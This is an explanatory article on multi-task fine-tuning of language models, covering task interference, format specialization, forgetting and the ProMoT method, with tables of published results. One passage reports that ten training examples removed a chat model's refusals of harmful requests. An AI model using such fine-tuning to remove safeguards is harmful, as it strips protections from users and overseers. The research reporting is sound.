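# Multi-task fine-tuning of text-to-text language models: interference between tasks and transfer to unseen tasks

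## What does it mean to fine-tune one text-to-text model on several tasks?

A language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting one small piece after another. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text. They then often fine-tune it by continuing to train it on a smaller set of example inputs paired with the outputs they want (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Multi-task fine-tuning combines examples of several tasks in one such run, so that a single model learns to perform all of them. Training on one task may improve the model's performance on another, because the tasks draw on much the same knowledge of language. It may also worsen that performance, because every task changes the same parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

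Joint training became much simpler once researchers wrote every task in the same form. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, built T5, a family of models that take text in and put text out, whatever the task. A short prefix at the front of the input tells the model what to do. Here are two examples in T5's format, with invented sentences:

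| Task | Input string | Output string |
|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment (RTE) | rte sentence1: The museum reopened in May after two years of repairs. sentence2: The museum needed repairs. | entailment |
| English-French translation | translate English to French: The museum reopened in May. | Le musée a rouvert en mai. |

In RTE, short for Recognizing Textual Entailment, the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first and answer "entailment" or "not_entailment". Nothing in T5's structure limits it to these two labels, so in principle it could answer "hamburger". Raffel and colleagues counted any such output as wrong, though they never saw one. The model also writes numbers as text. For a task of rating the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 5, they rounded each rating to the nearest 0.2 and trained the model to output it as a string such as "3.2".

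### One loss for every task

Both outputs in the table are sequences of tokens (words or fragments of words), so one loss function serves for both. For an input $x$, a target output $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ and model parameters $\theta$, the loss is

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

At each position the model assigns a probability to the correct next token, given the input and the correct tokens so far. The lower that probability, the larger the loss. If "entailment" is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. The French sentence adds one such term for each of its tokens.

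A mixture is the set of tasks in a run together with the share of examples each receives. Write $L_k$ for the average loss on task $k$ and $w_k$ for that task's share. The mixture loss is then a weighted sum:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k L_k(\theta), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

In practice, a training program approximates this sum by sampling. It draws each example in a batch from task $k$ with probability $w_k$, then moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the batch's loss. On average, that step is the weighted sum of the steps that training on each task separately would produce.

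Each task's share of the training examples needs some thought because datasets differ so much in size. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of RTE with 2,490 training examples and an English-French set with nearly 15.8 million. Pooling the two would give the model one entailment question for every 6,300 or so translations. Raffel and colleagues compared several rules for correcting such imbalances. When the loss sums over tokens, a task's influence on training depends on the length of its targets as well as its share of the examples, since a twenty-token translation contributes twenty terms and a one-word label perhaps one.

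### From separate heads to instructions

The older design divides the network. A shared encoder $g_\theta$ turns any input into a vector of numbers, and each task has its own output head $h_{\phi_k}$, which turns that vector into an answer:

$$f_k(x) = h_{\phi_k}(g_\theta(x))$$

For RTE the head can be a single layer that produces one score per label, while translation needs a whole text generator. Each head can have its own loss function and is trained only on its own task. All tasks update the encoder, so they can interfere with each other there. Wu, Zhang and Ré found in *When Multi-Task Learning Works* that if the shared part is too large, the network can memorize each task separately, with no transfer between them, while a shared part that is too small makes the tasks harm each other's performance.

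A text-to-text model has no separate heads. Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022), in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, write it as one function that receives a task prompt $p_k$ joined to the input:

$$f_k(x) = f_\theta(p_k; x)$$

When each task has its own output head, the RTE head can produce only RTE labels, whatever the rest of the network has learned. In a text-to-text model, only the input indicates which task is meant, and the model can answer in the format of a different task. Mueller and colleagues nonetheless found a similar overall amount of transfer, good or bad, in the two designs.

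For years, the dominant design was a shared encoder with a separate head for each task, until T5 popularized using short text prefixes instead of separate heads. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) later trained FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model, on more than 60 datasets phrased as plain instructions, such as a request to translate a sentence into Chinese. This method, called instruction tuning, aims to produce a model that can follow descriptions of tasks it has never trained on.

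T5 and its multilingual version, mT5, are encoder-decoder models, in which one part of the network reads the whole input and another writes the output. Qwen, Llama and Mistral are decoder-only models, in which a single stack of layers processes input and output as one sequence. The text-to-text framing covers both kinds. With a decoder-only model, developers usually compute the loss on the answer tokens alone, and the formulas above apply unchanged.

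Most studies of 2025 and 2026 use decoder-only models. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses Qwen2 and Llama, and *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (2026) includes Gemma2-9B in its experiments. Results on T5 concern the same training problem, but T5 models are older and were pretrained differently, so an effect measured on them may not be the same size in decoder-only models.

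### Adapting a model without retraining all of it

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A layer's weights form a matrix $W_0$, and LoRA replaces it with

$$W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, meaning that $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the addition holds 131,072, less than one percent as many. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. LoRA does not by itself keep tasks apart: when all the tasks in a mixture train the same $A$ and $B$, they can still interfere there.

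Soft prompts leave the model's weights unchanged, so removing the prompt leaves the original pretrained model. A language model converts each input token into a vector before processing it, and a soft prompt is a series of extra vectors placed in front of these. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) trained such vectors on labeled examples while keeping the model frozen. They found that the method matched full fine-tuning once T5 models reached billions of parameters.

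In in-context learning, the model performs a task from instructions or examples in its input, without further training. Brown, Mann and colleagues tested GPT-3 in three such settings in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). A zero-shot input contains only an instruction, a one-shot input adds one solved example, and a few-shot input adds as many as will fit, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. The paper leaves open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognizes one from pretraining. According to *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, practitioners often use the term "in-context learning" only where a model appears to be learning something new.

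Below is a complete one-shot test input. The instruction follows the template of Wang and colleagues, and the sentences are invented:

```
Translate English to German: The shop is closed today.
Das Geschäft ist heute geschlossen.
Translate English to German: The train leaves at nine.
```

A good continuation would be "Der Zug fährt um neun ab." English-German translation is a held-out task for a model fine-tuned on RTE and English-French translation, because the fine-tuning data contain no English-German examples. The model fails this task if it continues in French or with the word "entailment", even if it does well on the two tasks it was trained on. Its score on new examples of those two tasks is its in-distribution score.

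### How the scores work

Four measures recur in this literature, usually on a scale from 0 to 100:

- Accuracy is the percentage of inputs for which the model gives the correct label.
- Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, often ignoring capitals and punctuation.
- BLEU measures how many short word sequences in a translation also occur in a reference translation, with a penalty for output that is too short.
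- ROUGE measures how much of its wording a summary shares with a reference summary; the ROUGE-2 variant counts pairs of adjacent words.

BLEU and accuracy scores are not comparable. Wang and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter mT5 model scored 41.8 BLEU on English-French translation after fine-tuning on that task alone, whereas 41.8% accuracy on a balanced two-label task would be worse than guessing.

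All four also depend on the form of the answer. Before fine-tuning, the same mT5 model scored zero on OpenbookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, because it did not answer with one of the letters A to D. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 77.2. Part of that gain presumably comes from learning to answer with a letter, since random letters would score about 25.

### Interference, negative transfer and the choice of baseline

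Interference occurs during training when an update that helps one task damages another. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *DPI*, describe a "seesaw effect", in which optimizing for one task may degrade others. Interference can also arise when a model is trained on tasks one after another rather than together. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, found severe conflicts in supervised fine-tuning over several stages.

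Negative transfer is an outcome. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, give a formula from earlier work that, in words, reads:

negative transfer gap = error with the other data − error without it

A positive gap means that the other data made the model worse at the task in question.

Two tasks may interfere at many individual training steps and still both finish with better scores, if the benefit of what they have in common outweighs the harm. A task's score can also drop even if no update harms it. When the total number of training examples is fixed, every added task displaces examples of the others, so a model may do worse on a task simply because it was trained on fewer examples of it.

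The formula also does not specify what "without" means, and studies of fine-tuning use three different baselines. Mueller and colleagues compare a multi-task model with models fine-tuned on one task each. For held-out tasks, Wang and colleagues use the pretrained model before any fine-tuning as the baseline. In their main measure, Siboni and Rostami use an average mixture as the baseline and estimate how a score changes when a given training task replaces an average one, with the number of examples fixed.

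The choice can reverse the verdict. Suppose that a model fine-tuned on some mixture answers 64 percent of a set of reading questions correctly (all numbers here are invented):

| Baseline | Baseline score | Effect of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 40 | +24 |
| Average of comparable mixtures | 60 | +4 |
| Model fine-tuned on reading questions only | 70 | −6 |

The same 64 percent can be a large gain, a small gain or negative transfer, depending on what it is compared with. Someone who needs one model for many tasks might accept that score, but someone who cares only about reading-comprehension questions would do better to train on those alone.

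Wang and colleagues' results with mT5 show the same split. The model's accuracy on RTE was 47.65% before fine-tuning, 92.06% after fine-tuning on RTE alone, and 90.25% after fine-tuning on RTE mixed with English-French translation. The model trained on the mixture therefore scored 42.6 points higher than the pretrained model and 1.8 points lower than the single-task model. The 1.8-point gap is weak evidence of harm, because it amounts to five questions on a 277-question test.

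The single-task baseline is of little use for held-out tasks, since it would compare a model trained on the task with one that had never seen it. That leaves the pretrained model and the average mixture, and comparisons with them measure different things. A negative number in Siboni and Rostami's results means a training task helps the held-out task less than an average alternative would, but the model may still do better on the held-out task than it did before fine-tuning.

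## Why does fine-tuning on one task damage performance on others?

The damage is easiest to study when a model is fine-tuned on a single task, because no other task competes for its parameters or for a share of the examples. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their 13-billion-parameter mT5 model on one task at a time and tested it one-shot on eight held-out tasks. Two are classification tasks. In CB, the model judges whether a statement follows from a text, with "Neither" as a third possible answer, and in WiC, it judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In TriviaQA and Web Questions, it answers factual questions from memory. The other four tasks are translating from English into German and into Romanian, and summarizing news articles (XSum) and how-to guides (WikiLingua).

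For RTE, the input ended with the question "Is it true or false?" and the target was "True" or "False". The table gives one-shot scores before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on each of three tasks:

| Held-out task | Before | After RTE | After OpenbookQA | After English-French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 46.43 | 73.21 | 0.00 | 16.07 |
| WiC | 49.69 | 50.00 | 0.00 | 50.63 |
| TriviaQA | 17.58 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
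| Web Questions | 9.70 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| English-German | 3.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| English-Romanian | 1.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| XSum | 6.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| WikiLingua | 4.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Average | 17.5 | 15.4 | 0.0 | 8.6 |

While accuracy on RTE itself nearly doubled, six of the eight held-out scores fell to almost nothing. The average fell by only 2.1 points because CB, which closely resembles RTE, gained 27. WiC stayed near 50, about what random guessing gives. Putting four solved examples in the input instead of one did not help: TriviaQA then scored 0.11 and both translation tasks scored zero. (For the average after translation training, Wang and colleagues print 9.15 in their main results, but the eight scores in their appendix, used here, average 8.56.)

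Two other models showed the same pattern to different degrees. T5.1.1 XXL, which was trained only on English text before fine-tuning, dropped from 34.15 to 0.02 on TriviaQA after RTE training. PaLM 8B, a decoder-only model, lost less on TriviaQA after training on English-French translation, dropping from 44.69 to 37.09, but its English-German score fell from 23.85 to 3.77.

### Answers in the wrong format

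After 300 steps of fine-tuning on RTE, the model answered 90% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA with "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it responded the same way to more than 99% of requests for a German translation. With 64 examples per step, 300 steps amount to fewer than eight passes through RTE's small training set.

Wang and colleagues call this format specialization. They use "format" to mean whatever the sequences of a fine-tuning task have in common, such as their language, length, punctuation and capitalization. Every RTE example has the same two possible answers, so every example trains the model to output one of those two words, while the relation between the sentences varies between examples.

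The OpenbookQA run is good evidence that format matters. A model that had forgotten everything about word meanings but still answered "True" or "False" would get about half of the WiC questions right. The model fine-tuned on OpenbookQA got none right, so it must have been giving some other kind of answer, presumably one of the letters A to D that it had been trained to give.

After training on English-French translation, the model answered a one-shot request for a German translation with a fluent, fairly accurate French one, whereas the pretrained model had produced a fragment of German. Asked for the headquarters of Harley-Davidson, the fine-tuned model repeated the question, gave the right city and then wrote more questions and answers, which an exact-match score counts as a failure. Wang and colleagues give one example per task and no count of French answers, so it is unclear how common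 they were. The tendency to answer in French was also weaker on some inputs than on others, since the WiC score stayed near 50, although a model could score about that by copying the label from the solved example.

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) classifies format specialization as a form of forgetting that often appears early in training and may leave deeper knowledge intact. Format specialization differs from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the task it was trained on. The RTE model did well on new RTE examples.

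Newer models show a milder version of this problem. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models that take both images and text. After one model learned to count objects, it began to write counting-style captions for pictures, such as "There are 2 photos in the photo". The researchers measured how much probability the model assigned to number words while captioning ordinary images. Across training steps and methods, this bias had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the drop in performance on held-out tasks. Some of the lost performance returned when they then trained the model on a different task, which suggests that the first task had not erased the underlying skills.

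A fine-tuned model may also stop following instructions about format. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning raised the share of correct solutions on a set of math problems from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the fine-tuned model failed to follow the constraints included with the problems, such as using only lowercase letters.

### The shuffled-label test

To find out when the model learns the format, Wang and colleagues made a second version of RTE with randomly shuffled labels. The answers are still "True" and "False", but they are unrelated to the sentences, so a model can learn the format from this dataset but nothing about entailment. The researchers then computed the gradient, the direction in which training would move the parameters, on the same batch of inputs with real labels and with shuffled ones.

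A small example shows why the two gradients should start out alike. Let $z_j$ be the model's raw score for token $j$ as the first word of the answer, $p_j$ the probability it gives that token, and $y$ the correct token. One training example pushes the scores by an amount proportional to

$$\Delta z_j \propto \mathbf{1}[j = y] - p_j$$

where the first term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Suppose the pretrained model gives "True" and "False" a probability of 0.01 each. An example labeled "True" pushes the score of "True" by +0.99 and that of "False" by −0.01, and an example labeled "False" does the reverse. Together they push both words up by 0.98, and swapping the two labels changes nothing. Now suppose the model has learned the format and gives each word a probability of 0.5. The pushes are then +0.5 and −0.5 from one example and the reverse from the other, so they cancel.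 What is left to learn depends on which sentences go with which label, and shuffling destroys exactly that information. (In a real network each push is also multiplied by an internal vector that depends on the input, so this arithmetic holds only for the part those vectors share.)

The measurements are consistent with this explanation. The cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular, fell from about 1 at step 0 to about 0.2 by step 400. Most of the fall came after step 300, when nearly all of the model's trivia answers were already "True" or "False".

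The first number is more informative, because it means that almost none of the update at the start of training depends on which label belongs to which input. Calling the rest "format" is slightly imprecise, since the shuffled data also have the same input texts and label frequencies as the real data.

The cosine at step 400 is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues computed the shuffled-label gradient on a model that had already trained on real labels. Shuffled labels contradict that model's predictions on about half the examples, and training on them would make it unlearn what it knows about entailment. The low cosine shows that format no longer dominates the update, but not how much of the update still concerns format. The published curves also cover only the decoder's last layer.

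Also, the test shows only that format learning and the losses on held-out tasks happen at about the same time, not that format learning causes the losses. An intervention gives stronger evidence of causation. When the researchers first trained a removable soft prompt to learn the format and only then changed the model's weights, the RTE model kept its question-answering scores.

### How a habit spreads to other inputs

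None of this explains why a model that learns to write "True" after an RTE question would also write it after a trivia question, since the inputs look different and a large network could in principle treat them separately. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism. It studies facts rather than task formats, but the same mathematics applies to both.

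In their simplest model, a fact links a key (who or what the fact is about) to a value (the answer). Each key is a mixture of a vector $\mu$ that all keys share and a random vector $e_i$ of its own:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. When the model trains on new facts, the internal representation $h_a$ of an old fact also moves, roughly according to

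$$\dot{h}_a \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

Here $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error signal from the new facts. It is small when the new answers are scattered over the whole vocabulary, because their error signals largely cancel. If the answers all lie in one region of the vocabulary, the signals add up and every old representation shifts toward that region. RTE training seems to be an extreme case, since every answer is one of two words and the inputs share at least some structure with the prompts of other tasks.

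Palit and colleagues tested the idea on OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with a billion parameters. They picked facts the model could already recall, then fine-tuned it on documents about invented people. The old and new facts had no answers in common. Recall of the old facts collapsed while the model had learned almost none of the new ones. It recovered as the model learned more of the new facts, although the old facts never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined. When the new facts concerned real products, recall of the old facts did not recover by itself.

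In both cases the researchers recovered most of the old facts by subtracting the single strongest direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. This is direct evidence that a shared shift was hiding the facts, though it comes from one small model.

### Hidden skills and lost ones

Other experiments also find that models retain much of what they seem to forget. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model on invented biographies and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half.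 Even when they did this at the end of the second training stage, the model answered about 96% of the test questions correctly. Retraining on one half could not have taught it the answers to the other, so the model must have retained them.

Both sets of questions had the same form, so a literal change of answer format cannot explain this collapse. Zheng and colleagues describe what the model lost as task alignment, its ability to apply what it knows to a given task. They also found that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an obedient assistant cut its rate of refusing harmful requests from 100% to zero. Training it on ten examples of refusals brought the rate back to about 99%.

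*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports a similar recovery in a specialist model. Goedel-Prover-V2 writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Its training included 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics, followed by reinforcement learning on Lean alone, and its score on a test of calling software tools fell from 89.4% to nearly zero. Further training on 100 examples of tool use, all about Lean, substantially improved its use of tools in general.

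*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compares skills a model gained in pretraining with skills its developers added later, in post-training. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by roughly 8 to 15 points, but barely changed scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The more a skill had improved in post-training, the more it tended to decline, with a correlation of about 0.9. The paper concludes that fine-tuning pushes a model back toward its behavior before post-training.

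However, some of the damage is probably real loss. Palit and colleagues found that, besides the shared shift, each old fact drifts slightly in its own direction, and subtracting the shift does not repair this drift. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and raised its accuracy there from 44% to 73%. Accuracy on four other benchmarks fell by an average of 6.6 points. On one of them, ARC-Easy, it fell from 68% to 62%, a drop that is hard to attribute to format because ARC-Easy consists of easier questions from the same collection.

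### A theory of lost in-context learning

A fine-tuned model can fail a one-shot test by answering in the wrong format. It might also fail because it has stopped using the solved examples in its input. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) worked out when fine-tuning causes this second failure, using a model simple enough to solve exactly.

In this setup, a task is a vector $\theta$ of $d$ numbers. The correct answer $y$ for an input $x$ is $\theta^\top x$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the inputs follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A few-shot prompt contains $n$ solved pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a new input $x$. A zero-shot prompt contains only the new input. Pretraining minimizes the squared error on few-shot prompts from many random tasks, and fine-tuning then minimizes the error on zero-shot prompts from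 a single target task $\theta_0$.

The model is one attention layer. In attention, the query and key matrices determine how much weight each position in the input receives, and the value matrix determines what that position contributes to the output. Lee and colleagues use linear attention, which leaves out the softmax function that normally rescales the weights. With the parameters that turn out to be zero left out, the prediction is

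$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \left(x_i^\top Q\,x + q\right)\left(v^\top x_i + w\,y_i\right)$$

The last term of the sum is the new input, with $x_{n+1} = x$ and $y_{n+1} = 0$. The first bracket is the weight, which the query-key parameters $Q$ and $q$ control. The second is the content, which the value parameters $v$ and $w$ control.

The best parameters for pretraining are $Q = \Sigma^{-1}$ and $w = 1$, with $q$ and $v$ zero. The model compares each example's input with the new one and adds up the examples' answers, weighted by similarity. Given enough examples, this yields $\theta^\top x$ for any task. Without examples, the only answer in the sum is the blank one, so the model always predicts zero.

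Training all parameters on the zero-shot loss removes the model's ability to learn from examples, even examples of the task it trained on. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, so the term $x^\top Q\,x$ compares the new input with itself, which gives no information about the answer and only adds error. The loss is lowest when $Q$ is zero, $v$ is a multiple of $\theta_0$ and $q$ is the inverse of that multiple. The model then predicts $\theta_0^\top x$ exactly. But when $Q$ is zero, the model gives every example in a few-shot prompt the same weight, however similar it is to the new input. The examples' contributions average out toward zero, and so the prediction also goes to zero.

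**Training only the value matrix.** Here $Q$ stays at $\Sigma^{-1}$, so the comparison survives. The best choice for $v$ is $\theta_0/(d+4)$. The zero-shot prediction is then the right answer multiplied by a factor that varies with the size of the input, which is why a small error remains. In few-shot prompts the model still infers the task from the examples, but it adds a small pull toward the target task. With many examples and $w = 1$, its prediction approaches

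$$\left(\theta + \frac{\theta_0}{d+4}\right)^{\!\top} x$$

The table gives the errors for $d = 16$, no noise and $\theta_0^\top \Sigma\,\theta_0 = 1$, so always answering zero gives an error of 1. The few-shot columns show the limits for infinitely many examples. The opposite task, $-\theta_0$, reverses the sign of every answer.

| Training | Zero-shot, target task | Few-shot, target task | Few-shot, opposite task |
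|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All parameters, zero-shot loss | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value matrix, zero-shot loss | 2/(d+4) = 0.1 | 1/(d+4)² = 0.0025 | 1/(d+4)² = 0.0025 |
| Value matrix, zero-shot and few-shot losses | 2/(d+4) = 0.1 | 0 | 4/(d+4)² = 0.01 |

Training only the value matrix removes nine tenths of the zero-shot error and barely reduces performance on few-shot prompts. The remaining tenth also disappears if all the parameters are trained, but the model then loses all its few-shot ability.

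In the bottom row, training also includes few-shot prompts from the target task. The zero-shot loss does not determine $w$, the weight on the examples' answers, so the few-shot loss determines it. With $w = 1$, the model predicts 1.05 times the right answer on the target task, because the pull adds 0.05 to the prediction it makes from the examples. The few-shot loss removes this error by lowering $w$ to 0.95. On the opposite task, the pull subtracts 0.05, so the model predicts 0.95 times the right answer when $w$ is 1 and only 0.90 times when $w$ is 0.95. The shortfall doubles, so the squared error quadruples, from 0.0025 to 0.01. In general, the less a task resembles the target, the more the adjustment harms performance on it.

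Wang and colleagues saw something similar in mT5, though they trained all of its parameters. Putting a solved RTE example before every training input did not help on unrelated tasks. The model scored 0.03 on TriviaQA and zero on translation and summarization.

### From the linear model to real transformers

Lee and colleagues trained small linear attention models on such regression tasks, with five-dimensional inputs and 20 examples per prompt, and the measured errors matched their formulas. This confirms the mathematics but is weak evidence about how language models behave, because they have many layers, softmax attention and large feed-forward blocks (MLPs) between the attention layers, and are pretrained on text rather than regression problems.

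The linear model differs from mT5 in two further ways that matter for the mT5 results. It outputs a number whatever the task, so it has no answer format and cannot show format specialization. Its few-shot ability also requires many examples. With $d = 16$ and no noise, the pretrained model's error is 1 with no examples and 4.5 with one, and it needs more than 15 examples to do better than with none. The theory therefore describes the loss of a few-shot ability that a one-shot test would barely detect in this model.

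To see whether the same trade-off appears in a language model, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU. They used LoRA on the attention matrices and left the MLPs alone. The first row gives accuracy before fine-tuning, and the others give changes in percentage points:

| Matrices trained | Humanities, 0-shot | Humanities, 7-shot | STEM, 0-shot | STEM, 7-shot |
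|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.62 | 70.13 | 70.69 | 71.77 |
| Query, key and value | +5.69 | −4.07 | −2.42 | −5.05 |
| Value only | +6.59 | −2.38 | −5.47 | −0.42 |
| Value only, with few-shot loss | +6.00 | −1.77 | −18.45 | −6.48 |
| Key only | +2.81 | −1.06 | +0.06 | +2.30 |

Much of this agrees with the theory. Training the value matrix alone improved zero-shot performance at least as much as training the query, key and value matrices together, and it reduced few-shot performance less. Adding a few-shot loss to the training objective slightly improved few-shot performance on humanities questions but reduced it on science and mathematics.

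The protection was only partial. After value-only training, adding seven examples to the prompt lowered the humanities score, whereas it had raised the score before fine-tuning. Without examples, value-only training lowered the STEM score more than training all three matrices did. Training only the key matrix preserved few-shot ability best, which the theory does not predict, but it also taught the model much less. The test had 1,000 questions across four subject areas, so a difference of one or two points within an area amounts to only a few questions. Lee and colleagues call the MMLU results illustrative rather than conclusive.

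Some independent evidence supports the prediction that fine-tuning can hurt in-context learning even on the trained material. In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on invented news items and asked the models questions about them. In most runs, as a model got better at answering from memory, it got worse at answering with the same news item in its prompt. Longer training often restored this ability. Park and colleagues suspect damage to the circuits behind in-context learning but could not identify the cause.

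Most of the damage may occur in the MLPs rather than in attention. When Zhu, Gong and colleagues trained the whole language part of LLaVA-OneVision, an image-and-text model, on five tasks in sequence, its average score on eight held-out benchmarks fell by 23.3 points. Training only the MLPs lowered the average by 15.7 points. Training only the attention matrices lowered it by 0.6 points and still produced most of the gains on the new tasks. In a second model, LLaVA-NeXT, attention-only training lowered the average by 7.7 points, so its advantage varies between models. The linear theory does not include MLPs, so it cannot account for losses that arise in them.

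Palit and colleagues' results complicate the case for training the value matrix in particular. In a small attention-only transformer, they traced the shift that hides old facts mostly to the value and output matrices, with little contribution from the query and key matrices. This is partly consistent with the linear model, where training the value matrix also adds the same pull toward the target task to every few-shot prediction. That pull is one twentieth of the target vector when $d$ is 16, and it shrinks as $d$ grows. Lee and colleagues' formulas do not give the size of the equivalent shift in a real language model.

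## What happens when classification and translation are trained together?

A model trained on both RTE and English-French translation can't succeed by answering everything with "True" or "False", or everything in French, because either habit fails on the other task's examples. In *Preserving In-Context Learning Ability in Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, the first version of their two-stage fine-tuning paper, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) trained mT5 on this mixture using either ordinary fine-tuning or their own method, ProMoT (Prompt Tuning with Model Tuning).

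### How ProMoT works

Write $\theta_0$ for the pretrained weights and $L_k(\theta, P)$ for the average loss on task $k$ when the soft prompt $P$ stands in front of every input. The method has three steps:

1. Freeze the model and train one soft prompt per task: $P_k^* = \arg\min_P L_k(\theta_0, P)$. Each prompt is 100 vectors long. Training runs for 5,000 steps, and the researchers keep the saved version that scores best on the task.
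2. Freeze the prompts and train the model's weights on the mixture, with each example's own prompt in front of it: $\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_k w_k L_k(\theta, P_k^*)$. This stage starts from $\theta_0$ and takes up to 1,000 steps.
3. At test time, attach the matching prompt to RTE and English-French inputs. For held-out tasks, remove the prompts and give the model the plain input.

In the second step, each RTE example consists of the 100 RTE vectors, the two sentences and the question. Each translation example consists of the 100 translation vectors, the words "Translate English to French:" and a sentence. At test time, a request for a German translation includes neither set of vectors.

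The order matters, apparently because the prompt sets the answer format before the weights learn the task. Once the prompt has made "True" and "False" the likely answers, examples with opposite labels no longer raise the probability of both words. The weights can then learn which answer fits which sentences without learning to favor the two words on every input.

However, the prompts learn more than the format. With its weights still frozen and the RTE prompt attached, mT5 answered 91.34% of RTE questions correctly, against 92.06% after ordinary fine-tuning on RTE. The difference is two questions out of 277. A prompt that had learned only the two permitted answers would score about 50%. In translation, the prompt alone reached 39.28 BLEU, against 41.80 for ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues expect a prompt's small capacity to keep it from learning all of a task's content, but the RTE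 prompt left very little for the second stage to add.

### Results of the mixture

The table gives zero-shot scores for the two training tasks and one-shot scores for the eight held-out tasks. For the columns marked "with example", the researchers also put a solved example in front of every training input.

| Task | Pretrained | Ordinary mixing | Ordinary mixing, with example | ProMoT | ProMoT, with example |
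|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (trained) | 47.65 | 90.25 | 91.70 | 91.34 | 93.14 |
| English-French (trained) | 1.98 | 41.34 | 40.87 | 40.73 | 40.55 |
| CB | 46.43 | 80.36 | 87.50 | 83.93 | 85.71 |
| WiC | 49.69 | 51.10 | 53.29 | 51.41 | 52.04 |
| TriviaQA | 17.58 | 15.76 | 16.53 | 16.99 | 17.18 |
| Web Questions | 9.70 | 9.70 | 9.40 | 10.04 | 10.38 |
| English-German | 3.97 | 0.88 | 2.50 | 18.83 | 17.57 |
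| English-Romanian | 1.82 | 1.52 | 5.62 | 18.41 | 18.57 |
| XSum | 6.41 | 0.44 | 1.82 | 4.50 | 4.32 |
| WikiLingua | 4.59 | 0.72 | 4.33 | 2.89 | 3.56 |
| Held-out average | 17.52 | 20.06 | 22.62 | 25.88 | 26.17 |

Ordinary mixing and ProMoT perform about equally on the training tasks. ProMoT got three more RTE questions right and scored 0.6 BLEU lower on French translation. ProMoT was much better at translating into other languages, scoring 18.83 BLEU for German and 18.41 for Romanian, while ordinary mixing scored 0.88 and 1.52. Ordinary mixing made the model worse at translating into German than it had been before fine-tuning, even though one of its two training tasks was translation. It still raised the held-out average by 2.5 points, but only because the CB score rose by 34.

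ProMoT did not protect everything. Its summarization scores were several times those of ordinary mixing but still below the pretrained model's.

The researchers repeated the test with four solved examples in the input instead of one:

| Held-out task, four-shot | Pretrained | Ordinary mixing | ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 51.79 | 82.14 | 78.57 |
| WiC | 49.69 | 52.82 | 52.50 |
| TriviaQA | 19.02 | 17.75 | 22.26 |
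| Web Questions | 13.04 | 12.25 | 12.50 |
| English-German | 8.83 | 0.24 | 18.84 |
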